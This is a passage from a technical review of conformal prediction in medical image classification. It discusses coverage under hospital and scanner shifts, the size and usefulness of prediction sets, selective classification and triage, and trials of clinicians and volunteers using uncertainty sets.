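| Diagnosis | Accuracy, ISIC 2019 | Accuracy, Asan |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 64% | 86% |
| Naevus | 75% | 83% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 71% | 73% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 71% | 58% |
| Actinic keratosis | 51% | 52% |
| Dermatofibroma | 73% | 75% |

These figures do not show that the model works better for Asian patients with melanoma, because the two collections use different kinds of photograph and different lists of diagnoses (eight in ISIC 2019 and 12 in Asan), and each has its own network. A direct test of fairness would be to calibrate one classifier on a mixed group of patients and measure its coverage in each subgroup.

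Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti tested conformal sets with an 80% target and reported how often the true diagnosis was one of the two most probable labels in the set. On ISIC 2019, this was between 80% and 100% for each diagnosis, in men and women and in three age ranges. On the Asan images, which have no record of age or sex, it was roughly 70% to 90%. The paper does not report coverage by age or sex, but coverage can't be lower than this measure, because it also counts sets in which the true label ranks third or below. The ISIC figures are therefore encouraging, although some rest on very few patients. The test set has 48 dermatofibromas, an average of eight for each combination of sex and age range.

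The paper's summary of overall coverage is less convincing. It cites a maximum calibration error of 0.036 percentage points for the Asan sets as evidence that the method works. But with 1,274 test images, one image changes coverage by 0.08 points, and chance alone should produce gaps of more than a point. Either the figure measures something other than coverage on the test images, or the calibration and test images were not separate.

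### A new scanner or a new mix of patients

Moving a classifier to another hospital can reduce its coverage. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker trained and calibrated their tissue networks on slides from three of the five CAMELYON17 hospitals. When they applied the same thresholds to slides from the other two, coverage fell below the target.

Changing the proportions of tumour and normal tissue was also enough to make coverage fail, even when every patch came from the original hospitals. The invented test of 1,000 lesions described earlier shows why. Its sets covered 93% of naevi, 75% of melanomas and 70% of other lesions, and overall coverage was 90% because 85% of the lesions were naevi. At a specialist clinic where 50% of lesions are naevi, 35% are melanomas and 15% are something else, the same sets would cover only 83%.

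This kind of shift is easy to overlook because the images look the same as usual. It can also develop gradually within one hospital. The clinical fellow Lu and colleagues interviewed wanted hospitals to keep reviewing predictions and to recalibrate as diseases become more or less common.

An older study of prostate biopsies, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022), had already shown that a change of scanner can break the coverage guarantee. The researchers scanned the same 449 slides on two machines, so that only the scanner differed. When they trained and calibrated on images from one machine and tested on images from the other, the sets missed the true label more often than the chosen level allowed. The sets were valid when all the images came from the same machine. Coverage also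 failed on 330 slides from another laboratory in Stockholm and on 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that if the sets miss more often than they should, the hospital knows that something has changed. A statistical test needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the two new laboratories. Those were large changes, though. Reliably detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 85% would take about 300 labelled cases.

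They also tested the system on 179 biopsies of rare tissue types that pathologists find hard to classify. At a coverage target of 99.9%, the prediction sets left out the correct diagnosis in three cases, while the system without conformal prediction was wrong in 44. But 143 of the sets contained both "benign" and "cancer", so a pathologist would have had to examine 80% of the biopsies anyway. The three misses are 1.7% of the biopsies, far more than the tolerated 0.1%, so coverage did not hold for these tissue types.

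### What the remedies cost in labelled images

Engineers can guarantee coverage within each diagnosis by computing a separate threshold for each one. They compute the melanoma threshold only from calibration images of melanomas, and the program includes melanoma in a new patient's set if the image's melanoma score is no higher than that threshold. This works when the true diagnosis is unknown, because the program compares the score for each possible diagnosis with that diagnosis's threshold.

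Using a separate threshold for each diagnosis makes the sets longer. Suppose a single threshold admits any diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%, but covering 90% of melanomas requires a threshold of 4%. With separate thresholds, every mole with at least a 4% predicted chance of melanoma will have melanoma in its set.

Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis also protects coverage when the mix of patients changes. If the sets cover 90% of cases of each diagnosis, overall coverage is 90% in any mix, provided that each diagnosis looks the same at the new clinic as in the calibration set. Separate thresholds do not protect against a new scanner, which changes how every diagnosis looks. Olsson and colleagues used separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer, and their coverage still failed.

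Each diagnosis now needs at least nine calibration images for 90% coverage, or 19 for 95%. A random sample of 500 images from HAM10000 would contain about six dermatofibromas, too few for either target, so the program would have to put dermatofibroma in every set. Finding 19 would take about 1,650 images. A 99.9% target requires at least 999 images per class. Olsson and colleagues used that target with 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, enough to guarantee at most about 99.8% coverage for benign biopsies and 99.7% for cancers.

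Thresholds for groups of patients work the same way, except that someone must record each patient's group. A clinic that wants a separate threshold for each combination of seven diagnoses and six skin types needs 42 thresholds. A 95% target requires at least 19 images per threshold, so the clinic needs at least 798 images, and more if they are spread unevenly. With only 19 images per threshold, coverage for each combination would have a standard deviation of nearly five percentage points.

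If a clinic knows how its mix of diagnoses differs from that of the calibration set, it can reweight the calibration images instead of collecting new ones. Each image is weighted by the share of its diagnosis at the clinic divided by that diagnosis's share in the calibration set, and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker suggest taking the clinic's proportions from its patient records of past years.

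If 1,000 calibration images have the ISIC 2020 mix, 18 of them are melanomas. Reweighting the set for a clinic where 11% of lesions are melanomas counts each melanoma image about six times and each other image about 0.9 times. The reweighted set has about as much random error as 670 equally weighted images. More importantly, 18 images represent all the clinic's melanomas, so one unusual case can move the threshold noticeably.

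Reweighting for a change in the images themselves is much harder. The engineer would need to know how much more common each kind of image is at the new hospital than at the old one, and nobody can write down that ratio for photographs. Zou and Liu (2024, *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*) point out that if the new hospital can differ from the old one without limit, only a set containing every label guarantees coverage. Their method assumes a limit and picks a threshold that maintains coverage in the worst case within that limit.

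A simple version of this idea assumes that the share of true-label scores below any threshold differs by at most five percentage points between the two hospitals. Calibrating for 95% coverage at the old hospital then ensures at least 90% at the new one. But without labelled images from the new hospital, the clinic can only guess that five-point limit. Zou and Liu tested their method on simulated data, where they could control the size of the shift.

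The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate with local images. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker did this with 1,000 patches from the two new hospitals, and coverage returned to the target without any change to the network. However, all the annotated patches in CAMELYON17 come from 50 slides, an average of ten per hospital. If the calibration and test patches came from the same slides, the experiment shows only that the thresholds suit those slides, and coverage could be less reliable for the next patient.

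Every new hospital has to repeat this work, as does any existing one that buys a new scanner. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker also ask whether so many labelled images would be better used to improve the classifier. That's a reasonable question for a hospital whose classifier is poor, since recalibration can only compensate with larger prediction sets. A hospital that retrains its classifier will still need some images for calibration.

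Recalibration also restores only average coverage, so coverage at the new hospital can still be poor for patients the network often misclassifies. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method meant to find those patients. The method splits a small labelled sample from the new site into two parts, using one to train an "audit" model and the other as the calibration set. The audit model predicts whether the original network's top answer is right, which is an easier task than retraining the network and so needs fewer images.

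When there are two possible diagnoses, the conformal score uses the audit model's output instead of the network's probabilities. If the network classifies an image as benign with 97% confidence but the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the score uses 70% for benign and 30% for malignant. Prediction sets therefore tend to be larger for doubtful cases. The average coverage guarantee still holds because the calibration images were not used to train the audit model.

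Zhou and colleagues also have a version that guarantees coverage separately for cases the audit model classes as reliable and cases it classes as unreliable. Because the guarantee applies to the model's own groups, coverage among the truly unreliable cases can fall short to the extent that the model sorts them wrongly. They had in mind problems such as fraud detection, where patterns keep changing and new labels are scarce. A hospital is in a similar position, but it would have to split an already small sample in two.

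### Do Bayesian scores help on unfamiliar images?

A Bayesian network might maintain coverage better at a new hospital if its sampled networks give different predictions for unfamiliar images, making its prediction sets larger. Scemama and Kapusta tested this on everyday photographs and CT scans. For the CT scans, they trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise 11 organs in images sliced from front to back (coronal views) and calibrated them on 500 such images. They then tested the networks on the same kinds of organ sliced from side to side (sagittal views). The table shows the results on the calibration images for a 95% target.

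| Training method | Coverage of credible sets | Mean size, credible sets | Mean size, threshold sets | Mean size, APS sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94% | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 96% | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.58 |
| Variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| Sampling by simulated motion | 99% | 1.87 | 1.15 | 1.57 |

The last two methods were underconfident, so conformal calibration shrank their sets. On the sagittal views, some of the removed labels were correct. With the sampling method, switching from credible sets to threshold sets removed about one label per set and lowered coverage by about 21 percentage points.

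Calibration had the opposite effect on the overconfident ordinary network, where APS added about 0.3 labels per set and raised coverage on the sagittal views by about 10 points. The results were similar in the experiment with photographs. The credible sets of an ordinary network covered 88% of the calibration images, while those of three Bayesian methods covered 99%. Calibration removed useful labels from the Bayesian sets when the photographs were artificially degraded.

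Scemama and Kapusta conclude that an underconfident Bayesian method without a conformal step is generally better for someone who cares most about unfamiliar images. But much of the benefit comes from larger prediction sets, which a clinic can also get from an ordinary network by asking for 99% coverage instead of 95%.

At the 99% target, APS sets from the ordinary network covered slightly more of the sagittal views than credible sets from the sampling method did. But the ordinary network's sets were much larger, averaging 4.96 organs on the calibration images against 2.96 for the sampling method. The sampling method therefore seems to have added more useful extra labels. This is a rough comparison on one dataset, and Scemama and Kapusta ran the sampling method only once because it needed about 11,000 passes through the training data.

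A clinic can compute both kinds of set and return every diagnosis that appears in either. Adding labels never lowers coverage, so the combined set keeps the conformal guarantee for familiar patients and the extra labels that may help with unfamiliar ones. But familiar patients would get longer lists. On the CT images, the average set from variational inference would contain at least 2.97 organs instead of 1.18.

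Averaging many networks is not enough to maintain coverage. The prostate system of Olsson and colleagues used two ensembles of 30 networks each, and its coverage still failed on a new scanner. If all the networks make the same mistake, their agreement keeps the prediction sets small. A hospital can use its own labelled images to check whether the networks disagree more when the classifier is wrong. Zhou and colleagues list ensemble disagreement as a possible input to an audit model, which would let a hospital learn from its own cases how much to trust disagreement as a sign of error.

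## Are the sets small and coherent enough to act on?

A prediction set can contain the true diagnosis and still not help the doctor much. If it lists 30 conditions, or both a harmless mole and a melanoma, they have about as much left to work out as before.

### How long the lists get

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues counted set sizes on an easier version of Fitzpatrick17k. They removed every condition on which their network had a validation accuracy below 30%, which left 49 of the 114 conditions and raised overall accuracy from 37% to 54%. With a 90% coverage target, standard conformal sets had these sizes:

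| Labels in the set | Images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 87% |
| 2 to 4 | 77 | 95% |
| 5 to 9 | 102 | 88% |
| 10 to 49 | 588 | 95% |

Only 6% of these 813 sets contain a single condition, and 72% contain ten or more. The counts probably leave out a few dozen empty sets, since the listed sets have an average coverage of 94%. On the full collection, 90% of the sets contain at least ten conditions.

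The sets are large mainly because the network's first answer is wrong for almost half the images. Classifiers that choose among seven or eight diagnoses can't produce sets that large, and Zoravar's sets on HAM10000 averaged fewer than two labels. But a set of two diagnoses doesn't help a doctor decide whether to do a biopsy if one is harmless and the other is cancer.

### When there are only two answers

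Many medical classifiers have just two labels, such as benign and malignant, so a non-empty prediction set can contain only benign, only malignant, or both. A set with both labels always includes the true one but gives the doctor no information.

Suppose a two-label network classifies 85% of lesions correctly and the coverage target is 95%. To gain ten percentage points, the program must return both labels for at least 10% of lesions, and 10% is enough only if the network is wrong about every one of them. If a quarter of the network's least certain answers are wrong, the program must return both labels for 40% of lesions.

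*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* shows that longer lists of diagnoses can have the same problem. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker grouped the seven HAM10000 labels in their prediction sets into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. Most of the sets contained both groups. Raising the coverage target made this worse, because fewer sets had a single label.

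### Why a one-label set carries no guarantee

A clinic might decide to act only when the set contains one label and refer all other patients to a specialist. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker found several papers that use conformal prediction this way to raise accuracy, which they consider a mistake. The 90% guarantee applies to all sets taken together, not to the one-label sets alone.

They give an example with two possible labels and a 90% coverage target. One program returns the correct single label for 80% of patients, the wrong single label for 10%, and both labels for 10%. Another returns both labels for 90% of patients and the wrong single label for the other 10%. Both programs meet the target, but every single-label answer from the second is wrong.

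With two labels, the error rate of the one-label sets follows from a short calculation, which Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, set out formally. A set with both labels never misses and an empty set always does, so all the remaining misses must come from one-label sets:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one label}) = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

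Here α is the share of all sets that miss the true label. With α = 10% and no empty sets, the results are:

| Share of sets with one label | Error rate of those sets |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

This check takes little effort because a clinic can find the shares of one-label and empty sets from unlabelled images. It is only approximate, because a clinic that calibrates once doesn't know its exact miss rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers ignored this problem, and they give a corrected version of the check that holds with a chosen probability.

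With more than two labels, longer sets can also miss the correct label, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate of one-label sets. For the 49 skin conditions, the limit is 10% divided by 6%, which is more than 100%, so the guarantee would hold even if all 46 one-label sets were wrong. But 87% of them were right, and on HAM10000 the one-label sets were right more often than the target required. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker attribute such results to the network's confidence, which tends to be higher when the network is right. A clinic could get the same benefit by accepting only the most confident answers.

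*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a score designed to produce more one-label sets at the same overall coverage. If one-label sets rise from 50% to 80% of the total, the error rate in the formula falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the clinic still hasn't chosen that rate.

### Selective classification

Selective classification lets the clinic choose it. The program gives the network's top diagnosis if its probability is at least a cutoff $\lambda$, and otherwise gives no answer. In the version that Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker recommend, which comes from Angelopoulos and Bates' tutorial, the cutoff satisfies

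$$P\left(\text{top diagnosis correct} \mid \max_k p_k \ge \lambda\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration images. To find the cutoff, an engineer counts the wrong answers among the calibration images that each candidate would accept and calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate. The engineer then lowers the cutoff as far as that limit allows.

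Guaranteeing high accuracy on accepted images takes a lot of labelled images. Suppose one cutoff accepts 100 calibration images and two of the answers are wrong. The engineer can be 95% sure that accuracy is at least 93.8%. If a stricter cutoff accepts only 20 images, the engineer can be 95% sure only that accuracy is at least 86.1%, even if all 20 answers are correct. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker found that, on both skin and tissue images, the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell as they rejected more cases, because too few remained. On CAMELYON17, they could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration patches than with 1,000.

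The guarantee is also still an average, now over the accepted patients, so a program can meet it while missing most melanomas. And selective classification makes no prediction for the patients it rejects. StratCP, a method described in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), returns prediction sets for them. It first selects patients for whom the doctor can act on the network's answer, keeping the expected share of wrong answers among them below a limit such as 5%. The remaining patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a threshold calibrated on everyone would cover too few of them. StratCP therefore calibrates their sets only on cases that it would have deferred.

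Jin, Moon and Zitnik's poster *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* compares StratCP with standard conformal prediction on brain tumour slides. The task was to predict a mutation in the IDH genes that helps to classify the tumour. The standard method counted a case as confident when its set had one label. Of the cases it confidently called mutant, 9.6% were wrong, nearly twice the 5% limit. StratCP's error rate for such cases was 4.6%.

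One-label sets did not fail on a task with 39 eye conditions, where the standard method had an error rate of 4.0%. However, the standard method selected an average of 97.5 patients, compared with 119.2 for StratCP. Without a separate check, the clinic would not know whether its one-label sets were failing.

*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem more generally by letting the user define which sets are informative, such as those with at most two labels or those that exclude "healthy". The method limits the expected share of selected sets that miss the true label. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept or reject a case and another to build its set. It looks for the pair of thresholds that gives the smallest sets for accepted cases while keeping the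 error rate and the number of rejected cases within set limits.

### Conformal triage

Conformal triage is selective classification for a yes-or-no question, and it doesn't build prediction sets. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, summarise it as dividing patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, with guarantees for the first two. The clinic might require that at least 90% of the high-risk group have the disease and at least 99% of the low-risk group do not. An engineer finds a cutoff for each group from labelled local cases, again using an upper confidence limit on the error rate.

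These groups match what a busy department needs to decide, which is whom to see first and who can wait. But when the disease is rare, the low-risk guarantee needs a very high target to be useful. With as few melanomas as in ISIC 2020, a program could meet a 98% target by putting every lesion in the low-risk group. To guarantee 99.5% with 95% confidence, the clinic would need about 600 low-risk calibration cases with no melanomas among them.

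### Sets of related diagnoses

A longer list can still be useful if everything on it calls for the same response. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues therefore build sets that take account of a penalty chosen by the user. In their dermatology example, the penalty is the number of disease families represented in the set. The Fitzpatrick17k dataset groups its conditions into these families, so a list of five rashes from one family has a smaller penalty than a list of five conditions from different families.

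Their first method adds a penalty to the APS score:

$$s_\lambda(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r(y)} p_{(j)} + \lambda L(y).$$

The sum, as usual, adds the probabilities from the top-ranked diagnosis down to diagnosis $y$, which has rank $r(y)$, and $L(y)$ is the number of families those diagnoses come from. Suppose a network gives psoriasis 60%, squamous cell carcinoma 10% and eczema 5%, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Psoriasis scores 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. The carcinoma adds a second family, so it scores 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. Eczema is in the same family as psoriasis, so the penalty stays at 0.10 and it scores 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. The penalty makes sets stop sooner when the next label comes from a new family, but it never changes the order in which labels enter.

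The second method, called greedy because it picks the best label one step at a time, does change the order. At each step it adds the diagnosis with the highest value of

$$\frac{M - \mathcal{L}(S \cup \{y\})}{1 - p(y \mid x)},$$

where $S$ is the set so far, $\mathcal{L}$ counts the families and $M$ is the highest possible count. The running total of probabilities in this new order then becomes the conformal score, so the usual coverage guarantee applies.

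If there are nine families, eczema has a value of 8/0.95 = 8.4 once psoriasis is in the set, and the carcinoma has a value of 7/0.90 = 7.8. Eczema therefore enters before the carcinoma, although it is only half as probable. Every other condition in the psoriasis family also enters before the carcinoma, because even one with a probability of zero has a value of 8.

The table shows the average results for both versions of the collection.

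| Method | Families, 114 conditions | Labels, 114 conditions | Families, 49 conditions | Labels, 49 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sets | 6.1 | 41.8 | 4.6 | 17.0 |
| Penalised score | 5.6 | 34.7 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Greedy method | 2.9 | 64.2 | 3.1 | 29.4 |

On the full collection, the greedy method cut the number of families by more than half, but its sets grew from 42 conditions to 64. A doctor could use such a set only by reading the names of the three families and ignoring the individual conditions. A classifier trained to predict the family directly might identify the families just as well, but the study does not include one.

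The penalised score looks more practical on the smaller task. Its sets contained fewer families and fewer labels, and 470 of them had fewer than ten labels, compared with 225 of the standard sets. It helped much less on the full collection. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues suspect there were too few images to choose a good value of $\lambda$.

Counting families also treats all families as equally important. In the example, the greedy method puts the carcinoma behind a long list of rashes, so a threshold that stops partway down the list leaves out the one diagnosis that needs urgent treatment. Overall coverage stays at 90%, but more of the misses could be cancers. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues show a case of squamous cell carcinoma where the greedy method did well. The standard set had nine labels, some malignant and some not, while the greedy set had five, all malignant. To protect patients with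 cancer more generally, a clinic would need a penalty that depends on how dangerous each diagnosis is.

### Neighbouring grades of eye disease

Some diseases have ordered grades, and the sets can follow that order. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) through mild, moderate and severe to 4 (proliferative). If a network gives mild disease 40%, severe 35% and moderate 15%, a two-label APS set would contain mild and severe but not moderate, which makes little sense for a disease that gets worse in stages.

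*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* avoids such gaps by starting with the most probable grade and repeatedly adding whichever neighbouring grade is more probable. In the example, it starts with mild and adds moderate before severe. The conformal score is the total probability of the grades in the set once the true grade has been added, so the coverage guarantee still holds for patients like those in the calibration set.

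Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi trained and calibrated their networks on one Indian collection and tested them on another, IDRiD, with 455 images. With a ResNet-50 network and a 95% target, 22% of the APS sets skipped a grade. The new sets are built never to skip one, and they raised coverage of severe disease from 75.0% to 94.5%, while the average set grew only from 2.89 to 3.03 grades.

Coverage improved for severe disease because it lies inside the scale, so a set that spreads out from a neighbouring grade often includes it. Proliferative disease is at the end of the scale and saw no improvement. With another network and a 90% target, its coverage was 69%, compared with 71% for APS.

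The method does not fix the loss of coverage at a new hospital. With that second network, coverage of severe disease was still only 71%. In a third collection, Messidor-2, the target was 90%, but overall coverage was 68%, compared with 63% for APS.

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi suggest that a clinic could refer a patient whenever the highest grade in the set reaches a fixed level. That rule would be clear, but the sets contain an average of three of the five grades, so many patients with mild disease would probably be referred.

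### Choosing the action along with the set

Li and Yu put the doctor's next step into the calculation. Their method, HC-ROCP, chooses a prediction set and an action together. For ISIC 2019 there are four possible actions, and two dermatologists assigned a cost to each action for each diagnosis. These are three of the eight rows:

| True diagnosis | Routine follow-up | Dermatology referral | Biopsy | Urgent specialist care |
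|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Naevus | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Li and Yu count it as a serious error when a melanoma or a squamous cell carcinoma is sent to routine follow-up. For each image, the program considers every possible set $S$ and chooses the one with the lowest value of

$$\rho(S) - \beta\, p(S \mid x) + \gamma\, p(\text{severe} \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{action is harmful}\}.$$

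The first term, $\rho(S)$, is the worst-case loss of the best action if the true diagnosis is in the set, plus a 5% allowance for a worse outcome outside it. The second favours sets with a high total probability $p(S \mid x)$. The third, which Li and Yu added to an earlier method, ROCP, penalises routine follow-up in proportion to the probability of melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma.

Take a lesion with 80% for naevus, 20% for melanoma and almost nothing for the rest, and use the settings from Li and Yu's main ISIC example, $\beta = 11.93$ and $\gamma = 1.778$. Two sets compete:

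- Three harmless diagnoses (naevus, benign keratosis and dermatofibroma), with routine follow-up. Here $\rho$ is 5% of 10, or 0.5, and the first two terms give 0.5 − 11.93 × 0.80 = −9.04.
- All eight diagnoses, with a biopsy. The worst case is an unnecessary biopsy of a naevus, so $\rho$ is 3, and the terms give 3 − 11.93 = −8.93.

Without the penalty, the program would choose routine follow-up for a lesion with a 20% chance of being a melanoma. The penalty adds 1.778 × 0.20 = 0.36 to routine follow-up, so the program chooses a biopsy instead.

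The example also shows why HC-ROCP sets are so large, averaging 6.2 of the eight labels. Once a set contains both naevus and melanoma, a biopsy is the best action and $\rho$ is 3. Adding the other six diagnoses leaves $\rho$ unchanged and slightly raises the total probability, so the program lists all eight. Li and Yu acknowledge that their formula doesn't penalise size and say they use the sets mainly to choose actions. A doctor would learn something from the recommended action but very little from the list.

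On ISIC 2019, the penalty reduced the share of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas with serious errors from 1.84% to 0.66%, averaged over ten splits of the calibration images. The comparison with other methods is less favourable.

| Method | Coverage | Serious errors | Average cost | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-ROCP | 95.6% | 0.66% | 1.53 | 6.2 |
| ROCP, exact version | 94.3% | 1.84% | 1.48 | 5.7 |
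| ROCP, program released by its authors | 94.2% | 0.47% | 1.48 | 5.8 |
| APS | 94.3% | 0.34% | 1.91 | 4.6 |
| APS, separate threshold for each diagnosis | 94.1% | 0% | 1.90 | 5.7 |
| Lowest expected cost, no sets | – | 3.22% | 1.14 | – |
| "Always-safe" action, no sets | – | 0% | 1.25 | – |

The 1.84% comes from Li and Yu's own exact version of ROCP. The released ROCP program made fewer serious errors than HC-ROCP at a slightly lower cost, without any penalty, but its coverage was also lower. Plain APS made fewer serious errors with shorter lists, but at a higher cost. Always taking the safe action beat HC-ROCP on both errors and cost, so a clinic that accepts the dermatologists' own costs has little reason to prefer the more complicated method on this task. On chest radiographs, however, HC-ROCP cut serious errors from 4.68% to 0.54% at less than half the cost of always taking the safe action.

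All the lists in the table are long for eight diagnoses, which suggests that the classifier itself was often unsure. The test was probably also easier than the official one, because its 6,191 images match the size of the official test set without the unknown class.

### What zero errors in 42 cases can prove

HC-ROCP also checks whether the calibration data support a claim such as "at most 5% of melanomas go to routine follow-up". Li and Yu set aside a third of their calibration images for this check, including 302 melanomas and 42 squamous cell carcinomas. For each group, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors, and the claim passes only if that limit is no higher than the claimed rate.

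Neither claim passed with a maximum of 1%, but the claim for melanoma passed with a maximum of 5%. However, the policy selected at 5% had $\gamma = 0$, so the new penalty did not contribute to this result.

The claim for squamous cell carcinoma failed even at 5%, although the program had made no serious errors on the 42 cases. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in 42 independent cases is $(1-r)^{42}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

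$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/42} = 6.9\%.$$

A perfect result on 42 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 6%. To bring the upper limit on the error rate below 5%, the clinic needs at least 59 cases without an error. To bring it below 1%, it needs at least 299.

Li and Yu's own limit is much higher, at 21.6%, because they tested many claims at once. Each of their 336 candidate policies had one test of coverage and three of serious errors, making 1,344 tests. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5%, they allowed each test an error probability of 0.05/1,344, or about 0.004%. Using that instead of 0.05 in the formula gives 21.6%.

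With this correction, a 5% claim needs 199 cases without an error. Squamous cell carcinoma is rare enough in their data that finding 199 cases would take about 8,000 labelled lesions, for this check alone. Testing fewer policies would reduce the number of cases needed, but even a clinic that tested only one would need more than 42.

These limits assume the cases are independent. Many lesions in ISIC 2019 appear in several photographs. If the 42 images show only 30 different carcinomas, the limit for a single test could be as high as 9.5%.

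### Safety that comes from not deciding

A program can avoid dangerous errors by leaving nearly every decision to a specialist. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (Hui, 2025) used conformal sets to check whether breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous lines were in the right place. The target was 99% coverage for dangerous findings and 90% for everything else. On 2,958 test images, the program never confidently classified a badly placed tube or line as normal, which Hui considers the most important result.

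The program cleared none of the images as normal, although 1,435 of them showed no dangerous finding. It sent 90.4% to a specialist and flagged 9.5% for immediate intervention. Hui describes this as appropriate caution and calls the system a triage tool. The flags could help a radiologist decide which images to read first, but the other nine in ten images would still need a full reading.

In their chest radiograph experiment, Li and Yu added "refer to a human" as a fifth action and varied the penalty for choosing it. The program referred 22% of patients when the penalty was 0.7 and all of them when it was 0.3. In the second case no patient got a harmful action, because the program no longer made any decisions. A claim that a system makes no dangerous errors therefore means little unless we also know what share of patients it refers.

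## Do clinicians decide better when they see the uncertainty?

A probability or a prediction set helps a patient only if someone makes a better decision because of it. Most experiments with conformal sets have used volunteers and everyday images. Studies of doctors and patients have more often tested other kinds of AI advice, such as lists of suggested conditions, confidence values and explanations. Some AI products for skin conditions are already in use, but their published results are mostly about accuracy.

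### Volunteers with conformal sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 paid volunteers. Each volunteer did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group worked without help, a second saw the model's three most probable answers, and a third saw a RAPS set. The researchers chose the conformal threshold so that the sets and the three-answer lists had about the same coverage.

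Volunteers shown conformal sets were more accurate on every task than those shown three-answer lists, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

Part of this advantage may come from knowing the model's top answer, which a one-label set shows but the three-answer list did not identify. Conformal sets also helped most when they contained a single label. The trial had no group that saw only the top answer and its probability, so it is unclear whether the sets added anything beyond that information. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than the volunteers were, even when they had conformal sets. On the emotion task, the top answer was right 67.2% of the time.

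The volunteers also saw the correct answer after each attempt, so they could learn how much to trust the sets. But a dermatologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and never gets one for most of the lesions left in place.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with a single answer in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They analysed the responses of 599 people, who each chose labels for 16 images from a list of 1,000. Participants saw either no AI advice, the top answer with its softmax probability, the top ten answers with their probabilities, or a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target. Twelve of the 16 images had artificial blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the calibration images.

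When the degraded images were still easy for the model, people did best with the single answer. Their accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 85.7% for those with ten answers and 79.5% for those with conformal sets. The results were different for degraded images that the model found hard:

| Advice | Accuracy, images with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Accuracy, images with larger sets (91 labels on average) |
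|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets were clearly the best advice for the images with smaller sets, but for the images with larger sets, people did about as well with no advice. The correct label was in 90% of the sets in both columns, so participants often failed to pick it out of a long list. But each column covers only ten images, and the people without advice found one group much easier than the other, so the choice of images could account for some of the pattern.

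Across all the images, accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with conformal sets, so most of the gain came from having any AI advice. Sets of 30 or 91 labels are far larger than any that a classifier with seven or eight skin diagnoses can return, but similar in size to the sets of 42 conditions that Cortes-Gomez and colleagues got on Fitzpatrick17k.

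### Doctors with more than one suggestion

A search of PubMed, arXiv and the wider web found no study in which dermatologists used conformal sets to make diagnoses. The closest evidence comes from cardiology, where Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms. One group received a single suggestion for each case and the other received a set of possible diagnoses.

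The cardiologists with sets were more accurate. The advantage was 0.53 standard deviations for complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. Verbal explanations that fitted the case raised accuracy further. This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, a design in which the advice need not come from a working AI system. The result therefore supports giving doctors several suggestions, but the study didn't test whether conformal calibration produces good ones.

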